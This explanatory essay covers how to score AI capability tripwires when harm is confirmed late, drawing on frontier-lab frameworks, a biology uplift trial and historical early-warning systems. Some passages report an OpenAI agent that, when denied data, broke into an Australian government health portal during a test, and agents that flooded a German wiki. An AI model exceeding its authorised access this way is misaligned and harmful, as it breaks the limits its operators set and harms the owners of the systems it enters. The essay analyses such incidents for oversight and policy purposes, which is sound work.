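# Scoring AI capability tripwires when harm is confirmed late

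## What a capability tripwire is and how an alarm is scored

A capability tripwire is a specified ability of an AI model. Once a developer judges that its model has that ability, the developer must take specified protective measures. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have published tripwires since late 2023, mainly covering help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A developer raises an alarm when it declares that a model has crossed a tripwire or may have.

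Scoring an alarm requires records of how often it is right, how much it misses, and how often it goes off without cause. These records are hard to keep for AI tripwires because the harm may come to light years after the alarm, or the developer may prevent it in response to the alarm.

### The if-then commitment

A tripwire is one part of an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave that term its current use, though he credits the phrase to an earlier paper. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or even development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the developers whose policies he describes.

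Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect a dangerous capability within a year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive. The second group expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed an industry-wide version that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each further capability threshold.

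OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks shows the parts of such a commitment. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not know about and so have not patched) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and can turn them into working exploits, all without human help.
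- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, with only a broad goal to go on.

OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It is therefore to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level.

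This wording leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". A developer therefore also needs a trigger level, the test result or expert judgement at which it treats the tripwire as crossed. The wording can also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so a fair score would judge each alarm by the definition in force on the day the developer raised it.

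Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is harder than defining one. Ideally, testers would compare the results of people attempting the dangerous task with and without the model's help. Karnofsky considers this for weapons and dismisses it as impractical, most obviously because the participants would be making weapons. Most developers set easier tests instead. A poor result is good evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes might still lack the capability outside the laboratory, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so he thinks the developer should assume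 a strong possibility that the model has it.

Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. Testers may miss an ability that better prompting or additional tools would bring out, and a model may pass by recalling similar problems from its training data. To allow for missed abilities, some developers leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a capability is near, before it is plainly present. A developer can also raise a precautionary alarm because it cannot rule the capability out. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and then designated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Both practices will produce some alarms about models that turn out to lack the capability, and whoever scores the alarms has to decide whether to count those as errors or as an accepted result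 of deliberate caution.

### Capability, risk and compute

Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They left open whether to define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or something else. That choice determines what later events can prove.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that such a limit might say an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals do X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries specify the numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds,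 but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

The arithmetic of expected harm makes the difference plain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

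where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. Take some invented figures: 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $5 million per success come to $50 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $50 million. If only enough attackers for ten attempts can get hold of the model, though, the same doubling adds half a million. The model's capability is identical in the two cases.

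Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's Critical trigger as a capability threshold and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which refers to additional expected harm, as outcome-based. An outcome-based threshold involves a forecast of harm, which can be tested directly, over enough cases, against whether the harm occurs. A capability tripwire involves a claim about the model. Harm is only indirect evidence about that claim, because it also requires people with the access and the wish to cause it, and defences that fail to stop them.

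Compute thresholds are even less direct. They count the operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats this figure as a proxy, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The advantage is that developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

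### Four outcomes and four scores

Suppose that developers release 40 models, of which ten set off an alarm and 30 do not. Harm eventually follows from four of the ten and two of the 30. These invented numbers assume that somebody has decided in advance how bad an event must be to count as harm, and that decision can change every figure below. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The California and New York laws that Anterola and colleagues cite set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An event could easily meet the laws' threshold and fall far short of OpenAI's.

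Each model then falls into one of four cells.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 true alarms | 6 false alarms | 10 |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 28 correct silences | 30 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The usual scores are all fractions of these numbers, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Score | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that prove right | 4/10 = 40% |
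| Recall | Share of harmful cases that an alarm preceded | 4/6 = 67% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that set off an alarm | 6/34 = 18% |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of alarms that are false (one minus precision) | 6/10 = 60% |

One should also include the base rate, which is how common harm is whether or not the alarm fired. Here it is 6/40, or 15%.

The false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both have the same six false alarms in the numerator. The ratio is the share of alarms that were false, here 60%, and the rate is the share of harmless models that set off an alarm, here 18%. A critic of tripwires can cite the first figure and a defender the second, and both are correct. Someone deciding whether to believe an alarm needs the ratio, or equivalently the precision. The rate is useful to someone who is about to release a harmless model and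 wants to know how likely it is to set off an alarm.

The false-alarm rate is also much easier to lower without improving the alarms. Adding 360 small, harmless models to the example, none of them near a tripwire, cuts the rate from 18% to 1.5% (6/394) without changing precision, recall or the false-alarm ratio. So a published false-alarm rate means little unless the scorer states which models are in the denominator.

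Overall accuracy, the share of models in the two correct cells, is a worse guide because it mostly rewards not raising alarms when harm is rare. The tripwires in the example get 32 of the 40 models right, or 80%. A developer that never raised an alarm would get 34 right, or 85%, but would miss every harmful model.

### Counting models, developers or years

The model is the natural unit to score, since developers make their declarations about models. But successive models are not independent. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026 and assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same level. Counting a first crossing and nine successors as ten alarms would overstate the evidence, which is closer to that of a single alarm. One remedy is to count only the first crossing in each line of models.

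Scoring developers instead can change the result entirely. Say that five developers, A to E, made the 40 models in the example, as follows.

| Developer | Alarms | Alarms followed by harm | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four developers raised at least one alarm, and harm came from the models of three of them. Precision is now 75% and recall 100%. The false-alarm rate rises to 50% because one of the two harmless developers, D, raised an alarm. Scored model by model, C was wrong about all three of its models, with two false alarms and one miss. Grouping by developer counts C as a true alarm because it raised at least one alarm and some harm followed, which hides the fact that its alarms were about the wrong models.

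Grouping by calendar year may remove the contrast between cases. If the 40 models appear over four years, and every year has at least one alarm and at least one harm, then precision and recall are both 100%, and the false-alarm rate is undefined because there are no harmless years to divide by. The scorer also has to choose whether to count a harm in the year it happened or the year the model came out, which will often differ when harm is slow to appear. Grouping by developer or by year also shrinks the sample. With five developers, one case moves the base rate by 20 percentage points, and with four years, one case moves it by 25.

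Developers and years are still reasonable units to score for some purposes. A regulator deciding how far to trust one company's announcements would want that company's record, and a government deciding when to pay for extra cyber defence might care only whether a given year was dangerous. But a score for one unit cannot be used as a score for another.

### Two arguments from the record

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Evidence on AI risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Someone who worries mainly about acting too early will find it natural to argue, "No harm has followed, so the tripwire was set too low," meaning that even harmless models reach the trigger level. The argument is plausible, but it depends on four premises that people who make it may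 not notice.

One premise is that harm would have come to light and that investigators would have traced it to AI. If a company never learns that intruders were in its network, or learns of them but not of the model they used, the scorer still records the case under "no harm followed". Another premise is that enough time has passed. In the 40-model example, harm follows *eventually*, and a scorer who filled in the table six months after the last alarm might well find fewer than four true alarms.

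The argument also assumes that there are enough cases to judge by. Suppose each alarm has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. Three alarms in a row will then pass without harm 22% of the time (0.6³), so that outcome is only weak evidence against the tripwire. Ten in a row would pass without harm only 0.6% of the time, so that outcome would be strong evidence against it if the other premises held.

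The remaining premise is that the safeguards made no difference. This premise is awkward because the alarm is meant to trigger safeguards that prevent the harm. If they work, no harm is recorded, as the developer hoped, but the model lands in the same cell as a false alarm. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

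The four premises, if granted, imply only that the tripwire has low precision. Whether that makes its trigger level too low depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which the four cells don't measure.

Harm that follows an alarm also does not, by itself, show that the tripwire was right. The harm may not have come through the capability that the tripwire names, the attackers might have managed just as well without the model, or the hit may have been luck. If someone in the 40-model example had ignored the tests and assigned ten alarms at random, the chance that at least one of them would precede a harm would be about 85%. An alarm on every one of the 40 models would precede all six harms and achieve perfect recall, but its precision would be 15%, which is the base rate.

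A hit also doesn't show that the developer set the trigger level correctly. If the level was too high, the alarm could come when attackers already had the model and there was no time left to put safeguards in place. We would expect harm to follow, and the alarm would still count as a true alarm.

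## What counts as confirmation, and how long it takes

Confirmation is evidence that an alarm was right. The 40-model example accepted only harm as confirmation, but a scorer can also accept weaker evidence, which usually arrives sooner. There are three levels:

- Capability: the model can do what the tripwire describes.
- Uplift: the model helps real people do the dangerous task better than they could without it.
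- Harm: the harm that the developer feared has occurred, and it came about through the capability.

The confirmation delay is the time between the alarm and the evidence that counts as confirmation. It can be a few weeks for a capability and many years for a harm.

Uplift matters only when people misuse a model. OpenAI also prepares for the possibility that a model attacks systems without anyone asking it to. Nobody receives help in that case, so a scorer would confirm capability and then harm, without measuring uplift.

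### Capability: the Astra designation

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, 25 days after it raised a precautionary alarm about the model on 7 August. It based the alarm on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, and gave no scores. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would also test the model.

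Some of the evidence it added came from benchmarks. ExploitBench asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. That score is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed one task with the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by exploiting a different published flaw it recalled. To rule out recall, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days.

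The expert-led tests are more directly relevant to the tripwire. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into a higher level of privilege.

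Irregular, a security company, checked part of this with OpenAI's cooperation. The announcement of 1 September cites no outside test of the capability, but the system card, published two days later, includes Irregular's results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's testers had switched off the sandbox in their browser case.

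The tripwire refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests covers two targets, and Irregular's result counts against the word "hardened", unless the two companies use it differently. So outside evidence supports Astra's large gain in capability, but the claim that it crossed this tripwire still rests mainly on OpenAI's judgement. Both companies are reporting the flaws to the makers of the affected products and withholding the details until those makers publish fixes. Other people should then be able to check how serious the flaws were.

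### Uplift: a trial with 153 novices

OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology, but only as a precaution. The model passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI suspects that two of the four are now too easy to be informative, and it accepts that studies of people working in a laboratory may change its conclusion.

The largest public study of that kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers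 who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the AI did not appear to help on this measure.

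But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a success rate of about 12%.

The partial results, by contrast, favor the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a post hoc statistical model across all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling.

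So the trial makes a very large average effect on novices unlikely, at least for the models it used, but it neither confirms nor refutes an alarm about uplift.

Even the newest model in the trial was six months old when Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. The trial began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst risk at the frontier, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them will have changed.

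A trial like this takes time because researchers must recruit participants, teach them to use the equipment safely, wait while they work and then analyse the data. This one took almost eight months from the first session to publication. A scorer who waits for trials will usually judge an alarm about one model using evidence about an earlier one.

### Harm: four delays in a row

Harm takes longer to confirm because four things have to happen:

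1. Occurrence: the harm takes place, some time after the alarm.
2. Discovery: somebody notices it.
3. Attribution: somebody establishes who or what caused it, and whether AI contributed.
4. Disclosure: the people who know tell the people who keep the score.

Each step can be quick or slow regardless of the others, and one piece of work may complete two of them. The 2026 Medicare case is a good example because its dates are unusually complete.

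On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When one health agency's site refused it access to data, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It read files that were not public and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. The incident was far less serious than the harms tripwires are meant for, but the delays would arise in a serious case too.

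Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while searching its records for misbehaviour by its models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Attribution took no extra time because OpenAI found the incident in the records of its own agents.

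Disclosure took another 30 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The public learned of the break-in on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened. A scorer without inside information would have had nothing to record before then.

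The occurrence delay, from the alarm to the break-in, is harder to state. It is about four months if we count from February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability. That figure is meaningful only if the agent was running on a model the alarm covered.

Outsiders sometimes disclose an incident before the developer does. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not made the episode public.

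### Three biological cases

There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, but three older biological incidents, none involving AI, suggest how long each step can take.

Health officials in Oregon knew of a salmonella outbreak within days in 1984, but took about a year to learn that it was deliberate. Members of a religious commune had contaminated restaurant salad bars in September and October, and 751 people fell ill. Officials could find no food, supplier or water source that the restaurants had in common. Then the commune's leader publicly accused some of his former associates, and investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Török and colleagues did not publish the full epidemiological account in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* until 1997.

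In the summer of 1993, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials collected a sample, but the cause became known only after police had arrested members of the group for the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001 showed that the group had used a weakened strain made for vaccinating animals. Takahashi and colleagues, who reported those tests in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2004, found no human cases. A scorer looking for illness would therefore have missed an attempt at mass murder with a biological weapon.

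Confirmation can take more than a decade when a government conceals the cause. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and more than 60 people died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 US officials said publicly that they suspected an accident at the laboratory, but the dispute went on until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin accepted that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *Science* in 1994 by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

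| Case | Event | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | At the same time | Government 10 September, public 24 September |
| Oregon salmonella | September–October 1984 | Within days | About a year later | About a year later |
| Kameido anthrax | Summer 1993 | Smell at once, attack after the 1995 arrests | After the arrests, with laboratory proof in 1999–2001 | After the arrests |
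| Sverdlovsk anthrax | April 1979 | Within days | In dispute from 1980, settled by 1994 | 1992 |

Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and people remember these partly because they are strange. A one-year wait would have been too short in two of them and barely long enough in the other. In an AI case, investigators who knew who did it would still have to determine whether a model made a difference, which none of the investigators in these three cases had to do.

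### What reporting deadlines change

Legislators have started to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

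For the EU, Fortune (2026) gives a limit of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. Article 55 of the AI Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay". The specific limits are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
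- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

All of these deadlines shorten the disclosure step but not the steps before it. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If Australia had had a 15-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 26 August, 69 days after it happened instead of 84. The break-in would still have gone unnoticed for the first 54 days. A strict deadline could also discourage a developer from searching its old records, because finding an incident would start the clock.

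The deadlines also don't cover every incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that both SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The exception it identifies in SB 53 is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. On that reading, a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not have to be reported in California. A report to a regulator also may not reach whoever is scoring the tripwire. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but, according to Fortune, would not say when.

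### Near misses, unknown causes and faster research

Gomez and colleagues also tested such rules by drawing up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applying them to ten documented incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two a lesser alert and three no response. The criteria worked well where harm was sudden and AI's role was clear, as in GTG-1002, a state-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Ten incidents are too few to yield an error rate, and the researchers were judging their own criteria, but the harder cases are useful for testing a definition of confirmation.

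In one near miss, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. Criminals could have used the tokens to do far more damage. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual harm at two to three on a five-point scale and the potential harm at four to five. They would issue an alert, and they note that aviation authorities already require investigations of near misses.

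A near miss should not count as harm when a tripwire is scored, or the scorer could turn almost any alarm into a true one by imagining a worse ending. It may still confirm a capability if the ability named in the tripwire produced it. The Medicare break-in is evidence that an agent could get into a live government system without a person directing it, though not that it could defeat a hardened one. The Moltbook case is not evidence that an agent could break into a system, because human researchers found the weakness and the lapse was in the platform's security.

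In another case, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Gomez and colleagues' first criterion is whether AI was a cause, so the case is excluded immediately. That may be reasonable for a body deciding where to send help, but a scorer who does the same will count "we don't know" as "no", which will bias the scores towards showing that alarms are false.

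It is better to keep unknown cases separate and report a range. Suppose AI's part was uncertain in one of the four harms that followed an alarm in the 40-model example. Precision would then be between 30% and 40%, depending on how that case turned out. It might take a long time to narrow the range, because the police have the suspect and the developer has the chat records. Gomez and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which developers see the dangerous use of a model but not the harm, while those who could assess the harm cannot see the use.

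Harm from automated AI research is even harder to confirm, because no single event would count as the harm. The fear is that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer control it. The capability can be tested in the ordinary way. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, and OpenAI still placed it below High for self-improvement. But a change in the pace of research can be seen only after some time has passed, by comparison with an earlier pace.

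OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two routes to its Critical threshold. One requires AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm that this had happened until months after the speedup began.

Smaller changes would take longer to see. Suppose the best models' score on some index has been rising by 15 points a year, and individual models typically land within three points of the trend. If the pace doubles, the typical new model will be six points above the old trend after about five months, which is far enough to be hard to dismiss as chance. If research becomes only 20% faster, reaching that gap will take two years. Even then, the cause might be more computing power or more staff.

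Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Regulators would watch for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. They add that this needs a reliable baseline, and that too few AI incidents have been recorded to provide one. For AI research, developers would have to record their pace before automation changes it, because the baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

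### Speed against relevance

Evidence about capability arrives first, but a capability can exist for years without hurting anyone. Some invented probabilities show how much is lost. Suppose that after an alarm there is a 90% chance that the model has the capability, a 50% chance that it gives real people uplift if it does, and a 10% chance that serious harm follows if there is uplift. The chance of harm is then

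0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5%.

Confirming the capability raises the estimated probability of harm only to 5%, because we were already nearly sure the capability existed. Confirming uplift raises the probability to 10%. Confirming the capability should be enough for someone who wants to know whether the developer's tests work, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

The strongest negative finding is that the model lacks the capability, because this rules out harm through that capability and makes the alarm false at every level. The absence of observed harm is weaker evidence, since the model may still have the capability and people may even be using it. A trial that finds no uplift falls between the two, and its value depends on whether it was large enough to detect uplift.

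The same alarm can therefore have a different status at each level. By OpenAI's own account, Astra's cyber alarm was confirmed as a true alarm about capability after 25 days. Whether it was also a true alarm about harm could remain unknown for years.

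## How long to wait before calling an alarm false

An unconfirmed alarm may be false, or the evidence may not have arrived yet. To tell the two apart, a scorer needs a confirmation window, which is the period after an alarm when a confirmation counts in its favour. The alarm is open during this window, and the scorer counts it as false if the window closes without a confirmation.

The window is a rule that the scorer chooses. It is easy to confuse with two facts about the case, the confirmation delay, which runs from the alarm to the evidence, and the lead time, which runs from the alarm to the harm. If OpenAI's cyber alarm of February 2026 covered the agent in the Medicare case, the lead time was about four months, and the confirmation delay, up to the day the public heard, was about seven and a half. If the break-in had also been serious enough to count as harm, the alarm would have been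 scored false under a six-month window and true under a 12-month one.

### Where the edges go

It is safer to start the waiting period on the date of the alarm than at public release, because a model can do damage before it is released, as the Medicare agent did during an internal test. For GPT-6 Astra, the period would start on the day of OpenAI's precautionary alarm rather than at the Critical designation 25 days later. Starting at release would cover misuse by outsiders, who cannot misuse a model they don't have, but it would miss damage done during internal tests.

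The closing date is harder to set, because a harm can happen inside the window but come to light after it closes. If the scorer goes by the date of the evidence, the window has to be long enough for the harm to happen, be traced and be disclosed. The scorer can instead go by the date of the harm and allow extra time for news of it to arrive, say 12 months for the harm and another six for the news. An alarm is then less likely to be called false because investigators were slow to trace the harm, but the final score comes six months later.

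*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026), a study of mildew in a single vineyard, has unusually exact rules for the remaining cases. It defines an event as the first day of mildew risk after at least five clear days, so that a short break does not turn one episode into two. An alert is valid if an event begins three to seven days later, a near miss if the event begins one or two days outside that range, and a strict false alert otherwise. "Mistimed" is a better term than "near miss" here, because it avoids confusion with near misses such as the Moltbook case.

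In the vineyard study, a mistimed alert counts as neither a detection nor a strict false alert. Dimitrovski and colleagues had good reason for this, because their risk days come from records of fungicide treatment, and a grower may spray a few days before or after the danger is greatest. The dates of AI harms will often be uncertain too. If a tripwire has a 24-month window and the harm arrives in month 25, the scorer should list the late harm separately and still count the alarm as false. Otherwise the window would in effect be 25 months.

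The vineyard rules also require at least three days' warning. A similar minimum for AI would exclude a harm that occurred the day after the alarm, before anyone could have put safeguards in place. That harm should count if the score is used to decide whether to believe such alarms, because the alarm was right about the danger, but not if the score is used to judge whether they come early enough to be useful.

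### Eight hours in intensive care

Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, chose an eight-hour window for a system that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is at risk of circulatory failure. They defined circulatory failure as a raised level of lactate in the blood, together with either low blood pressure or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. The system estimates the risk every five minutes and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a set level. It then stays silent for 30 minutes so that one deteriorating patient does not set off continuous alarms.

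They score it as follows:

- Precision is the share of alarms that circulatory failure follows within eight hours.
- Recall is the share of circulatory failures with at least one alarm in the preceding eight hours, ignoring the last five minutes.

Precision counts alarms and recall counts events. If three alarms precede one failure, precision gains three true alarms and recall gains one detected event.

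The system caught 90% of failures, and its first alarm came an average of two hours and 32 minutes before the failure. That average depends partly on the window, which caps measured lead times at eight hours.

An eight-hour window suits the way a hospital works. Hyland and colleagues calculate that a doctor on an eight-hour shift who responded to every alarm would need to check each patient only every second shift. The staff on duty can also act within the period the alarm covers. And the window is short enough that an alarm raised at random would be right only about 3% of the time, because failure followed within eight hours at 3.1% of the moments they scored.

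Hyland and colleagues found that the alarms in eight-hour stretches that did not lead straight into a failure were unevenly spread. They suspect that failures just before or after those stretches explain the pattern. If so, the cut-off meant that some correct warnings were counted as false because the failure took longer than eight hours to arrive.

Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, object that a fixed window ignores urgency. Two patients may both have a 60% chance of failure within eight hours, but one faces most of that risk in the first hour and the other in the last. A system that estimates only the eight-hour total treats them the same. Yèche and colleagues instead estimate the risk at each time step within the window and give priority to imminent danger, which improved a combined measure of precision and recall by up to 11%.

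### Two years for currency crises

Economists who try to predict currency crises have mostly used much longer windows. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the best-known system, which monitors monthly figures such as exports and the real exchange rate. When an indicator passes its threshold, it signals that a crisis may come within 24 months.

They chose each threshold to minimise a noise-to-signal ratio. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, write the adjusted version of it as

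noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

Each letter is a number of months:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by recall, with each month counted as one observation. A worthless indicator scores 1 because it signals as often in quiet times as before a crisis. The best indicator in Berg and Pattillo's replication was the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, which scored 0.25. Its signals were four times as frequent in the two years before a crisis as at other times.

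The length of the window affects every number in that table. Up to 24 monthly signals can count as good for a single crisis, and an indicator collects all 24 if it stays past its threshold for the full two years beforehand. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000) found that the real exchange rate ranked first on the ratio but only 15th on the share of crises that it signalled at least once, because it was far out of line for long periods before some crises and gave no signal before many others.

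Edison, an economist at the Federal Reserve, writes that the three economists set the 24-month window "somewhat arbitrarily", in line with what other researchers were using, and applied it to every indicator. She uses it as her own starting point but warns that results depend heavily on such choices. Osband and Van Rijckeghem use 12 months in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, and Edison mentions a Goldman Sachs model that did reasonably well at three months. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists an inability to predict exact timing among the shortcomings of early-warning systems. A two-year window makes that weakness harder to see, since an alarm gets the same credit whether the crisis comes one month later or 23.

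A long window also delays scoring. Berg and Pattillo point out that someone using the system in April 1997, just before the Asian crisis, could have set the thresholds using data only up to April 1995. For any later month, it was too early to know whether a crisis would follow within 24 months.

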